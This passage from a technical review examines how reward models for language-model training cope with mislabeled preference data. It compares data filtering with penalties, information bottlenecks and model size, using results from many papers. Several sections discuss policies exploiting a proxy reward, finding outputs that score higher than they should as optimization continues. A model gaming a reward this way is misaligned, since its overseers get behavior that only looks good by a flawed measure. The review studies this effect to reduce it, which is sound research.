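| Standard | None | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-Teaching | Two networks select examples for each other | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| CDR | Shrinks less important weights | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.682 |
| LabelWave | Stops when predictions start to fluctuate | 0.241 | 0.446 | 0.729 |
| SelectMix | Mixes selected examples | 0.270 | 0.453 | 0.741 |
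| SelectiveRM | Leaves some labels unmatched | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Most of the improvement came from ignoring some of the labels. A version that ignored some labels but left the embeddings out of the cost achieved between 83 and 87 percent of SelectiveRM's gain in $R^2$. On the safety dataset, SelectiveRM also helped more than using a much larger language model. With standard training, moving from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 72-billion-parameter version lowered the mean squared error from 0.087 to 0.078, while SelectiveRM achieved 0.066 with the smaller version.

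The resulting policies improved less. A policy initialized from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained against SelectiveRM scored 0.745 on the safety benchmark HarmBench, compared with 0.727 for standard training. On two other safety benchmarks, scores rose from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684.

The best $\kappa$ was close to the proportion of correct labels, which developers would have to estimate. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to look for suspect labels in public datasets. It flagged 1.4 to 6.1 percent of labels in the three datasets in their experiments, but 39 percent in Anthropic's data and 48 percent in SHP, another set of human preferences. These high rates may partly reflect disagreement between annotators or poor predictions by the model behind the tool. A developer who relied on them would discard nearly half of SHP.

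### Restricting the model or cleaning the data

Whether filtering is appropriate depends on whether the unusual labels are mistakes or real differences in preference. In the earlier example of 100 similar pairs, 25 labels disagree with the majority. If those 25 are mistakes, a perfect filter would remove them and the reward model could correctly learn a large score gap. If they record the views of a quarter of annotators, the right gap is about 1.10 points, but filtering would leave 75 labels that all agree, and training on them would push the gap far higher. At a gap of 5, the expected loss on a fresh label would be 1.26 nats, worse than the 0.69 from giving both responses equal probability, although accuracy would still be 75 percent.

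CRM treats ambiguous pairs as noise, including pairs that people find hard to judge. One published example compares two lists of useful phrases for travelers, and reasonable people could prefer either. SelectiveRM assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores. Its theoretical guarantee covers the error only on examples that the filter keeps, so it does not protect people whose preferences the filter tends to remove. The experiments would not detect this harm either, because they measured success with majority-style labels or a single language model's judgments.

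Some results suggest that filtering can also make a reward model miss real distinctions. With 40 percent of the labels reversed, CRM's higher RewardBench average came mostly from reasoning, where it scored 86.15 percent compared with the standard model's 72.49. It did worse on Chat Hard, which has trickier comparisons, scoring 34.92 percent compared with 44.08. When trained on unaltered UltraFeedback data, CRM was about 12 points less accurate on safety than the standard model. Rare but important pairs tend to have a high loss early in training, and a filter that removes them at that stage may prevent the model from ever learning them.

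Penalties keep every pair, but they can suppress rare distinctions. A distinction that matters in only one pair in a thousand can lower the average loss by at most about 0.0007 nats compared with guessing on those pairs. If learning it would raise the penalty by more than that, the total loss is lower when the model ignores it. More examples of the same kind would make the distinction worth learning. This risk applies to GRM and to InfoRM's information penalty, but less to BSR, which doesn't penalize balanced score gaps.

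The available direct comparisons do not establish that either approach is generally better. Zhang and colleagues compared CRM with label smoothing, which keeps every pair but discourages large score gaps. Averaged over five tests, CRM was ahead by 4.3 points both without added noise and with 20 percent of the labels reversed, and by 6.3 points with 40 percent reversed, where label smoothing did slightly worse than standard training. But label smoothing is a weak representative of penalties, since it was also unreliable in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where GRM did much better.

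SelectiveRM performed best in Pan and colleagues' comparison, but Co-Teaching, the older method on which CRM builds, did slightly worse than shrinking weights and much worse than early stopping. The details of a method seem to matter more than whether it restricts the model or selects the data. No one appears to have compared GRM or BSR directly with CRM or SelectiveRM.

Penalties and cleaner labels can be combined. BSR improved results on Skywork-Reward, which other researchers had already filtered for quality, so a penalty can still help after cleaning. Iterative data smoothing combines softened labels with early stopping. GRM's text-generation loss and CRM's selection of pairs act on different parts of training, and a developer could use both. The reward model would then learn a rare distinction only if examples of it passed the filter and fitting them helped enough to outweigh the penalty.

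## Capacity control in other neural networks

Most methods for limiting the complexity of reward models come from research on other neural networks, especially image classifiers. The first version of the InfoRM paper relied on this research to argue that a less complex model copes better with wrong labels. Image data allow cleaner tests than preference data, because researchers can start with labels that are nearly all correct, replace a known share of them, and check whether the network fits the errors.

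### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters fitted all 50,000 random labels, but classified only 9.78 percent of test images correctly, no better than guessing. The same network trained on the true labels with the same settings reached 85.75 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, another network fitted 95.2 percent of about a million random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones.

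They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples, each described by $d$ numbers. A dataset of 100,000 preference pairs contains 200,000 responses. If no response appears twice and each enters the network as 4,096 numbers, about 404,000 parameters would be enough to give every recorded winner a score of 1 and every loser a score of 0. Ordinary reward models have thousands of times as many parameters.

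Limited capacity therefore can't explain why such networks predict well when the labels are correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as the central puzzle that these networks generalize even though the set of functions they can represent is not simple.

Common regularization methods restrict a network in different ways. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which is equivalent to confining them to a ball around zero. Dropout sets randomly chosen unit outputs to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one combination of units. Early stopping limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. Pruning deletes weights, which reduces the range of functions the network can represent.

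Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay and dropout made less difference than expected. Weight decay raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 85.75 to 86.03 percent. With both weight decay and dropout, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90 percent of the random labels. AlexNet, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay, so a penalty can be strong enough to prevent memorization. But the researchers concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

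When they randomized only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned what they could from the correct labels while memorizing the rest. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels first can help or hurt a network that later learns a real task, and that the harm comes from specialization in the later layers. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reviews studies in which memorization did not lead to overfitting, and reports no consensus on which parts of a network memorize. Some evidence points to the last layers, while other studies found the responsible units scattered throughout the network. This makes it hard to know which parts of a reward model to restrict.

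### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

Networks can memorize wrong labels, but they usually don't do so at the start of training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20 and 80 percent of the labels with random ones in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

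The researchers also measured how complicated the learned function was at each stage, using the proportion of images whose predicted class would be altered by a change too small for a person to notice. A higher proportion means that the boundaries between classes run more densely through the data. This proportion rose sharply as the networks moved from learning the real pattern to fitting the noise. Fitting wrong labels evidently takes a more complicated function, which gradient descent reaches later. That supports the usual practice of training reward models for a single pass. However, validation accuracy peaked at a lower level when the data contained more noise, so stopping at the right time didn't undo all the damage.

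In a second experiment, Arpit and colleagues varied the number of hidden units. On MNIST, networks with 4,096 units per layer were close to their best possible accuracy with clean data, but noisy data required larger networks. If limiting capacity protected a network from noise, the best size would instead shrink as the noise increased. On CIFAR-10, larger networks also did better when some of the images were random noise, but size had no noticeable relationship with validation accuracy when the labels were random.

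Their explanation is that a large network has room to store the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the others, whereas a small network has to use the same units for both. They add that a smaller network would be enough if the noisy examples were removed. This is a hypothesis, but it would also explain how a large reward model could memorize wrong labels and still predict well.

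Regularization slowed the memorization of random labels. The researchers trained separate networks on true and random labels, using each method at various settings. Dropout was best at lowering accuracy on random labels without lowering validation accuracy on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on images slightly altered to fool it. These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because a method can slow memorization without preventing it in a long enough training run. They support limiting a network's effective complexity rather than its size.

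### Fixed encoders and regularized representations

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations*, make the theoretical case for lower capacity, and InfoRM cites their paper. They divide a classifier's error into two parts. The approximation error is how far the best function that the network can represent falls short of the ideal, and it shrinks as the network grows. The estimation error comes from having limited, noisy data. For wrong labels that fall evenly on the other classes, they bound it by approximately

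$$\frac{16}{1-\frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1}}\sqrt{\frac{V\log(Ne/V)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $K$ the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ the share of wrong labels. $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the network could label in every possible way, so it grows with capacity.

Noise enlarges the second part of the error but not the first. With enough data and no noise, the bound on total error is lower for the larger of two networks, but there is always a noise rate above which it is lower for the smaller one. Preference pairs have $K=2$, so the factor in front is $16/(1-2\varepsilon)$. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the bound doubles. Bringing it back down would take roughly four times as many labels, so 100,000 labels with this much noise give about the same bound as 25,000 correct ones.

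But the argument compares upper bounds, and for large networks the bounds are far too loose to show which network has the lower error. If a network can fit every labeling of its training examples, $V$ is at least $N$. At $V=N$ the bound exceeds 11 even without noise, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues had already used random labels to show that VC dimension and related measures can't explain how well large networks generalize.

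In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues started with image encoders pretrained on unlabeled images. They either froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on top of it, or trained both. Freezing the encoder gave better results when many labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the classes. Training both was better when few labels were wrong, or when the errors followed a pattern, such as always mistaking one class for the next. *Reusing Embeddings* found a similar difference between good and poor annotation in reward models.

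The high noise rates in these experiments are less extreme than they sound. When 60 percent of labels are wrong across ten classes, the correct class still receives 40 percent of the labels and each wrong class receives less than 7 percent. In the formula above, this has the same effect as reversing a third of preference labels, and 45 percent wrong has the same effect as reversing a quarter.

Because neither choice was best throughout, Cheng and colleagues looked for a compromise. They keep the encoder trainable and add a second small network beside the classifier. The second network learns from the images without seeing the labels. For each pair of images $n$ and $m$ in a batch, a penalty compares the distance between their label-free features $t$ with the distance between the classifier's outputs $s$:

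$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \text{average of}\;\; d\!\left(\frac{\|t_n-t_m\|^w}{M_t},\; \frac{\|s_n-s_m\|^w}{M_s}\right),$$

where $M_t$ and $M_s$ are the average distances in the batch, $w$ is 1 or 2, and $d$ measures the difference between the two ratios. Memorizing a wrong label gives an image a very different output from similar images, so it raises the penalty. The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, for networks trained from scratch.

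| Wrong labels | Standard, best pass | Standard, last pass | With penalty, best pass | With penalty, last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, spread evenly | 61.29 | 32.83 | 69.02 | 65.13 |
| 80%, spread evenly | 38.46 | 15.05 | 61.94 | 56.78 |
| 40%, always the next class | 67.28 | 56.60 | 73.38 | 58.51 |

When label errors were spread evenly, the penalty prevented most of the decline in accuracy late in training, and accuracy after the last pass was higher than the standard network's best. When the errors followed a pattern, almost all of this late advantage disappeared. The penalty also slightly lowered the best accuracy of two other methods that already handled patterned errors well. Results with labels from human annotators were closer to those with evenly spread errors. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10 with human labels, the penalty raised accuracy from 77.69 to 88.74 percent.

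The penalty can only work as well as the features do. In a simplified two-class case where the network has otherwise memorized everything, Cheng and colleagues prove that its final error is

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2+\Delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is small if the label-free features separate the classes cleanly and large if they don't. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the error ranges from 0 to 12.5 percent. Pictures of cats and dogs form fairly distinct groups without any labels. Better and worse answers to the same question may not, since they can share a topic, a style and most of their words.

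None of these experiments tested a smaller encoder or a narrow layer such as InfoRM's.

### The original deep variational bottleneck

InfoRM took its approximations from *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* by Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), who first tested their method on MNIST with accurate labels, a 256-dimensional bottleneck and a range of values for the bottleneck weight β. The best setting, β = 0.001, had a test error of 1.13 percent, compared with 1.34 percent with dropout and 1.38 percent for an ordinary network, which misclassified 25 more of the 10,000 test images. In earlier research, two other regularizers had errors of 1.17 and 1.23 percent.

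When β was very small, the encoder learned to make its noise almost zero, and test error rose above training error, a sign of overfitting. When β exceeded about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the bottleneck held less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. In the best range of β, the bottleneck held between 10 and 100 bits per image.

The researchers also tried a bottleneck with only two dimensions, the closest thing in the paper to a test of width. Accuracy fell, as expected, but the gap between training and test performance grew, when it should have shrunk if narrowing the layer reduced overfitting. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the narrow version could also learn correlations between the noise in its two dimensions. Still, the paper's evidence for reducing overfitting through β is much stronger than its evidence for doing so through width.

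On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained the bottleneck on features from an existing network with 80.4 percent accuracy. With β = 0.01, the new classifier reached 80.12 percent and kept only about 45 bits per image. Without the penalty (β = 0), it kept over 10,000 bits and reached 78.87 percent, compared with 78.75 percent for a version with neither noise nor penalty. Nearly all of the gain came from the penalty, since the sampling noise alone barely changed accuracy.

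The bottleneck also made the classifier harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image. An attack was designed to make the networks classify 30 ImageNet images as soccer balls. It succeeded on all 30 against the ordinary networks but on only 17 against the bottleneck, where it also needed much larger changes. The other 13 images were still misclassified, though not as soccer balls. Such robustness is appealing for reward models because policy training also searches for inputs that score higher than they should. However, those inputs are entirely new responses, and the test covered only small changes to existing images.

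Later research revised the penalty. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes the conditional entropy bottleneck, which penalizes only the information that the label doesn't account for. InfoRM's derivation starts from the same quantity. The conditional version compared favorably with the 2016 method in its creator's experiments, possibly because it doesn't force the representations toward a standard normal distribution.

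### Discriminators that change during training

A reward model resembles the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, much as a policy learns to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. But the discriminator keeps learning as the generator improves, whereas developers usually stop training the reward model before policy training begins. The discriminator's training labels are also always correct, because the researchers know which images are real.

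Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, added an information bottleneck to the discriminator and let β change as training went on. They choose a limit $I_c$ on the average KL divergence $D(x)$ between each representation and the standard normal distribution. After every training step, they update β by

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \beta + \eta\big(\mathbb{E}[D(x)] - I_c\big)\Big),$$

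where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the bottleneck carries more information than the limit allows, β rises and the penalty becomes stronger. If it carries less, β falls, possibly to zero. With the values they used for imitation tasks, $I_c = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.00001$, a bottleneck that stayed at 20 nats would push β from 0 to 0.1 in about 500 steps.

The method replaces β with another setting, $I_c$, but $I_c$ is easier to interpret because it is an amount of information and so means the same thing in any network.

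In the imitation tasks, a simulated human figure learned movements from recordings of real people. The discriminator compared the figure's movements with the recording, and its output served as the reward. Small fixed values of β gave the same results as no bottleneck. Large values sped up early learning but worsened final performance, and the adaptive rule did best overall. For a dance, the average error in joint rotation was 1.31 radians without a bottleneck, 1.14 with random noise in the last hidden layer, and 0.40 with the full method. The full method also had lower error than either kind of noise alone on the other four movements, though the difference was tiny for running. Peng and colleagues explain that without a penalty, the network can learn a representation in which the noise has little effect.

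They also used the bottleneck to learn a reward function from an expert's demonstrations in a maze, then trained a new policy on that reward in a mirror image of the maze. A reward function that fit only the original route would fail there. The table gives average returns over five runs; higher is better.

| Reward learned with | C-shaped maze | S-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | −15.3 | −0.2 |
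| No bottleneck, gradient penalty | −9.1 | −0.1 |
| Bottleneck, β = 0 | −25.5 | 62.3 |
| Bottleneck, adaptive β | −10.0 | 74.0 |
| Bottleneck, adaptive β, gradient penalty | −9.2 | 156.5 |
| Expert's own return | −5.1 | 153.2 |

This comparison of a bottleneck with and without its information penalty is one of those missing from the InfoRM papers. In the C-shaped maze, the bottleneck was harmful without the penalty and useful with it. In the S-shaped maze, the bottleneck produced most of the improvement with no penalty (β = 0), and the extra 11.7 points from adding the penalty are well within the variation between runs. The gradient penalty, which discourages sudden changes in the discriminator's output, did as well as the bottleneck in the C-shaped maze but was useless alone in the S-shaped maze. Which part of the method matters therefore depends heavily on the task.

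Like InfoRM's fixed β, an adaptive limit would not prevent a reward model from memorizing labels. Half a nat per response would allow one dimension to have a mean of 0.80 for the recorded winner and −0.80 for the loser, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The recorded winner would then have the higher value in about 97 percent of pairs.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving GANs with A Dynamic Discriminator*, changed the network's width instead. During training, a layer that normally has $M$ filters and $N$ inputs uses only $\rho M$ filters and $\rho N$ inputs. If $T$ is the total number of steps, the fraction at step $t$ is

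$$\rho_t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2T} \;\;\text{(growing)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho_t = 1 - \frac{t}{2T} \;\;\text{(shrinking)}.$$

The growing network gains newly initialized filters as it widens. The shrinking network uses a new random subset of its filters at every step, but its earliest layers stay at full width. A layer at half width has a quarter of its usual weights. The researchers trained GANs on different numbers of face images and measured the distance between the statistics of generated and real images; a smaller distance is better.

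| Discriminator | 100 images | 2,000 images | 140,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width | 179.21 | 78.82 | 3.75 |
| Half width | 137.31 | 63.36 | 4.73 |
| Growing from half to full | 181.03 | 63.16 | 3.53 |
| Shrinking from full to half | 50.37 | 23.47 | 3.74 |

The fixed networks behaved as classical theory predicts. The smaller one did better with little data and worse with a lot. This is among the clearest evidence that reducing width can limit overfitting, though these networks overfit because they had too few images, not because the labels were wrong.

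The shrinking network did much better than the half-width network despite being wider for almost all of training, so size does not explain the difference. The random choice of filters probably helped, because it works like dropout and prevents any fixed group of filters from memorizing the images. Training a network that uses a different random half of its filters at every step of training would help to separate this effect from that of the change in width.

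More varied data could help as much as changing the network. With 2,000 images, randomly altering the training images scored 15.62, better than the shrinking discriminator, and combining the two scored 14.56. Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and note that the benefit for transformers, the kind of network behind language models, is uncertain. They also fix their schedule in advance, whereas *Dynamically Masked Discriminator for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) monitors the discriminator and masks some of its features when its learning slows.

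### Double descent

The face-image results fit the classical view that a model can be too small or too large for its data. That view is incomplete, because test error often falls again if the model keeps growing, a pattern called double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues demonstrated it in modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). In one experiment, described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they trained ResNet18-type image networks on CIFAR-10 with 15 percent of the labels wrong, for up to 4,000 passes through the data. As the networks became wider, test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again.

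*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains that test error peaks when the network can just barely fit all of its training labels. At that size, only one or a few of the functions it can represent match every label, so training has to produce one of them, even if it behaves wildly between the training examples. A much larger network can match the same labels in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one with fairly small weights.

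Linear regression makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that there are $n$ examples with $d$ independent, normally distributed features, that the labels contain random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that training picks the solution with the smallest weights whenever several fit perfectly. On average, the label errors increase the squared error on new examples by

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\;\;\text{if } d < n-1, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 n}{d-n-1}\;\;\text{if } d > n+1.$$

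With 100 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the increase is as follows:

| Features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The models with 110, 200 and 1,000 features all fit every wrong label exactly, but the wrong labels harm the largest model least because it spreads their effect over many weights. This spreading can also weaken the real pattern. If the pattern depends equally on all 1,000 features, a model trained on 100 examples recovers only about a tenth of it. Large models therefore do well only when a modest number of strong features account for most of the pattern, which is plausible for a pretrained language model.

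The number of parameters is thus a poor guide to overfitting. Halving the size of a network that is far beyond the peak can move it closer to the peak and make its predictions worse. The peak's position also depends on the amount of data, so a medium-sized network can do worse with more examples. According to *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), wrong labels raise the peak and shift it toward larger networks. The formula above predicts the higher peak, since the added error is proportional to the variance of the label errors. The shift makes sense because wrong labels are harder to fit. The same paper also reports that the peak does not appear in every task.

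Regularization can flatten the peak. In 2021, Nakkiran and other colleagues proved that for certain linear models, a well-chosen penalty on the size of the weights removes it. In the regression example with 100 features and 100 examples, if the real pattern and the label errors contribute equally to the variation in the labels, the expected error without a penalty is infinite. With the best penalty, it is about 0.62 above the minimum, compared with 1 for a model that ignores the features. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that early stopping also made double descent less pronounced, and concludes that larger networks with early stopping are usually the better choice when there is plenty of data and little label noise.

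Recent papers treat double descent as less mysterious, and perhaps less important, than it first seemed. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that researchers had seen it about three decades earlier and that it also occurs in linear models and random forests. It adds that larger models beyond the peak can fit the training data equally well with solutions that are more compressible, and in that sense simpler, despite having more parameters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that parameter count may just be a bad measure of complexity. It also notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because of early stopping and the way gradient descent works.

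A full-size reward model that makes a single pass over its data probably does not come close to fitting every label, so it is unlikely to show a peak in test error. A small head on a frozen language model could be more likely to show one. A linear head on 2,048 features can typically fit even random labels on up to about 4,000 preference pairs. Training it to convergence on a noisy dataset of roughly that size, without a regularization penalty, could put it near the worst ratio of parameters to data.

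## Do larger reward models overfit more?

Larger reward models have usually predicted preferences better than smaller ones, even when the labels came from people who often disagreed. If the extra capacity went mainly into memorizing wrong labels, the larger models should have predicted worse. However, larger language models also usually start with a better understanding of text, so these results don't prove that capacity itself is harmless. The clearest cases of harm from size come from small networks that researchers trained from scratch to score robot behavior.

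### Summaries and simulated preferences

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. The training sets contained 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. If those rates held throughout, going from the smallest model to the largest would add about 11 points, and going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would add about 3.

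These labels were noisy. On a sample of the comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time, which by the earlier arithmetic implies an individual error rate of about 16 percent. The larger models still predicted new labels better. When trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model approached the accuracy of a single person.

The larger model was also better at fine distinctions. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 79.4 percent of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for other people. But the larger model was still biased toward longer summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, it preferred the improved version only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people.

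Policies improved with size too, but Stiennon and colleagues always gave the policy and the reward model the same number of parameters, so either could have caused the improvement. Gao and colleagues separated the two in their gold and proxy simulation. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters, held the amount of training data fixed, and varied the proxy's size a thousandfold.

In their formula for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$, the same $\alpha'$ worked for every proxy size, while $\beta'$, which describes the later losses, fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The gold score peaks at

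$$d = e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = \beta' e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}.$$

With illustrative values $\alpha' = 1$ and $\beta' = 0.5$, the peak is 1.36, at a distance of 2.7. Lowering $\beta'$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a distance of 4.5. A larger proxy therefore led to a better policy and allowed more optimization before the policy got worse. In best-of-$n$ sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and the later losses again shrank as the proxy grew.

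With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster as the researchers added data. The threshold hardly depended on size, although Gao and colleagues caution that this contradicted some of their other internal findings.

The researchers tried drawing the labels at random, but this made the results noisier, so they used labels without errors. The experiment therefore can't show whether a larger proxy fits more wrong labels. But it counts against the broader claim in the first InfoRM paper that complex reward models generalize poorly to the new responses a policy produces.

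### The reward model for InstructGPT

OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT policies with up to 175 billion parameters, but used a reward model with only 6 billion, for reasons that had little to do with overfitting. They found that reward models with 175 billion parameters could potentially reach a lower validation loss, but that their training was less stable.

The instability mattered because the researchers also used the reward model as the starting point for the value function, a network that predicts future reward during reinforcement learning. Using two extra networks of that size would have greatly increased the compute needed for policy training. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. The choice of the smaller model shows that a larger reward model may not be worth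 the extra compute, but it doesn't show that a larger model fits more of the errors in preference data.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Benchmark results are mixed when the larger and smaller reward models differ in other ways. *RM-R1* (2025) points out that among the InternLM2 and Skywork reward models, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform versions with 20 or 27 billion. But Skywork built its smaller model on Llama 3.1 and its larger one on Gemma 2, so those two differ in base model as well as size.

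RM-R1's reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, all start from Qwen2.5. Their average score on three benchmarks rose as model size increased from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models also gained more from reward-model training.

*CodeScaler* (2026) compares its reward models for code, in three sizes, with two from other developers. The next table gives the average benchmark score of policies trained against each reward model, the average score when the reward model picks the best of eight programs, and the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench.

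| Reward model | Trained policy | Best of 8 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 35.40 | 38.16 | 78.83 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 37.20 | 39.82 | 82.86 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 38.56 | 44.15 | 84.05 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 33.19 | 40.48 | 72.20 |
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 29.33 | 41.17 | 81.46 |

Within the CodeScaler family, all three measures improved with size. But the smallest CodeScaler model led to a better policy than either of the other developers' models, which both have more than four times as many parameters. Differences in training data and methods between families probably mattered more than size.

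*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that validation loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters. Its reward models learn during pretraining to tell different policies' responses apart. That task doesn't require preference labels, so the result is weak evidence about whether larger models fit annotators' errors more closely.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) measured how a reward model's size affects the policy. Their reward models are judges that read two stories and pick the better one instead of scoring each. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

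The researchers used online DPO to train a policy against each small judge. At every step, the policy generated two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and DPO updated the policy using that choice. The gold judge then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a higher rating means winning more often.

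With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, larger judges that answered directly led to higher-rated policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. The trend was less regular for judges that reasoned before answering. As in Gao and colleagues' simulation, the small judges learned from a model's verdicts, so the labels contained no errors by the standard the researchers later used to rate the policies.

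### Small networks trained from scratch

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) came closest to varying only the reward model's capacity. They trained reward models for simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. Each network started from random weights, so the larger ones did not begin with better features. The standard network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and the larger ones had three or four layers of 256 units. They tuned the training settings for each size and ended training when the validation loss stopped improving.

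Larger networks did not reliably lead to better policies. Performance rose steadily with size only in the feeding task with 52,326 comparisons. In the reaching task with the same number of comparisons, it rose at first and then dropped below the level of the smallest network. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to do worse. Validation accuracy generally agreed with the policy's performance, so the decline on small datasets looks like ordinary overfitting.

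Those 780 comparisons contained even less information than 780 independent ones would have. The researchers recorded 40 runs of the robot and compared every possible pair, so each run appeared in 39 comparisons. InstructGPT had a similar problem when it treated all the pairs from one ranking as independent evidence.

Tien and colleagues also compared two of the learned rewards with the true reward using EPIC, a measure that is 0 when two reward functions are equivalent. On the kinds of states in the training data, the three-layer network was closer to the true reward than the standard one (0.210 compared with 0.233). On the states that the policy visited during reinforcement learning, it was farther away (0.707 compared with 0.598). The extra capacity seems to have improved the fit where there were data and worsened the extrapolation, although this comparison covers only two networks.

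The labels in the capacity experiments always followed the true reward, so wrong labels can't explain the harm. A more likely cause is that the reward models relied on coincidences in the data. In nearly all recorded runs of the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, even after the spoon had passed the mouth and moved behind the person's head.

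More capacity could not make up for a missing feature either. In the scratching task, the policy still failed when the researchers gave the reward model more data and more units. Performance improved dramatically once they added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch, which the network could in principle have computed from its other inputs. Pretraining may similarly give a language model useful features that it would not learn from preference data alone.

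### Size when the labels are wrong

Few experiments vary both the size of the reward model and the share of wrong labels. In the InfoRM simulations, larger proxy reward models did better even with a quarter of the labels reversed. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested two models on Anthropic's preference data after reversing between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. It measured the reward margin, which is how much higher preferred responses score than rejected ones on average. The margin halved when about 16 percent of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa, the smaller model, and about 33 percent for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

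The paper suggests that greater capacity may make a reward model more robust. But the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and a large margin is not always a good sign. In the earlier example where 75 percent of annotators prefer the first response, the ideal score gap is 1.10 points. After 23 percent of the labels are swapped, the best-fitting gap is half as large. A model that keeps most of its margin at higher noise levels might therefore be overconfident rather than robust.

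Accuracy changed much less than the margin. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The scores also depended more on length as the share of swapped labels grew. The correlation between score and length was 0.16 after training on clean labels and 0.39 after training on 50 percent swapped labels, which contain no information about the preference.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five passes over HelpSteer2 after replacing some or all of the labels with random ones. With half the labels replaced, the model scored 0.757 on RewardBench and 0.629 on RM-Bench. With all of them replaced, it scored 0.532 and 0.452, close to chance. A model this size is large enough to memorize random labels, but it still learned much of the shared preference when half the labels were random. The experiment had no smaller model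 for comparison, so it can't show whether size helped or hurt.

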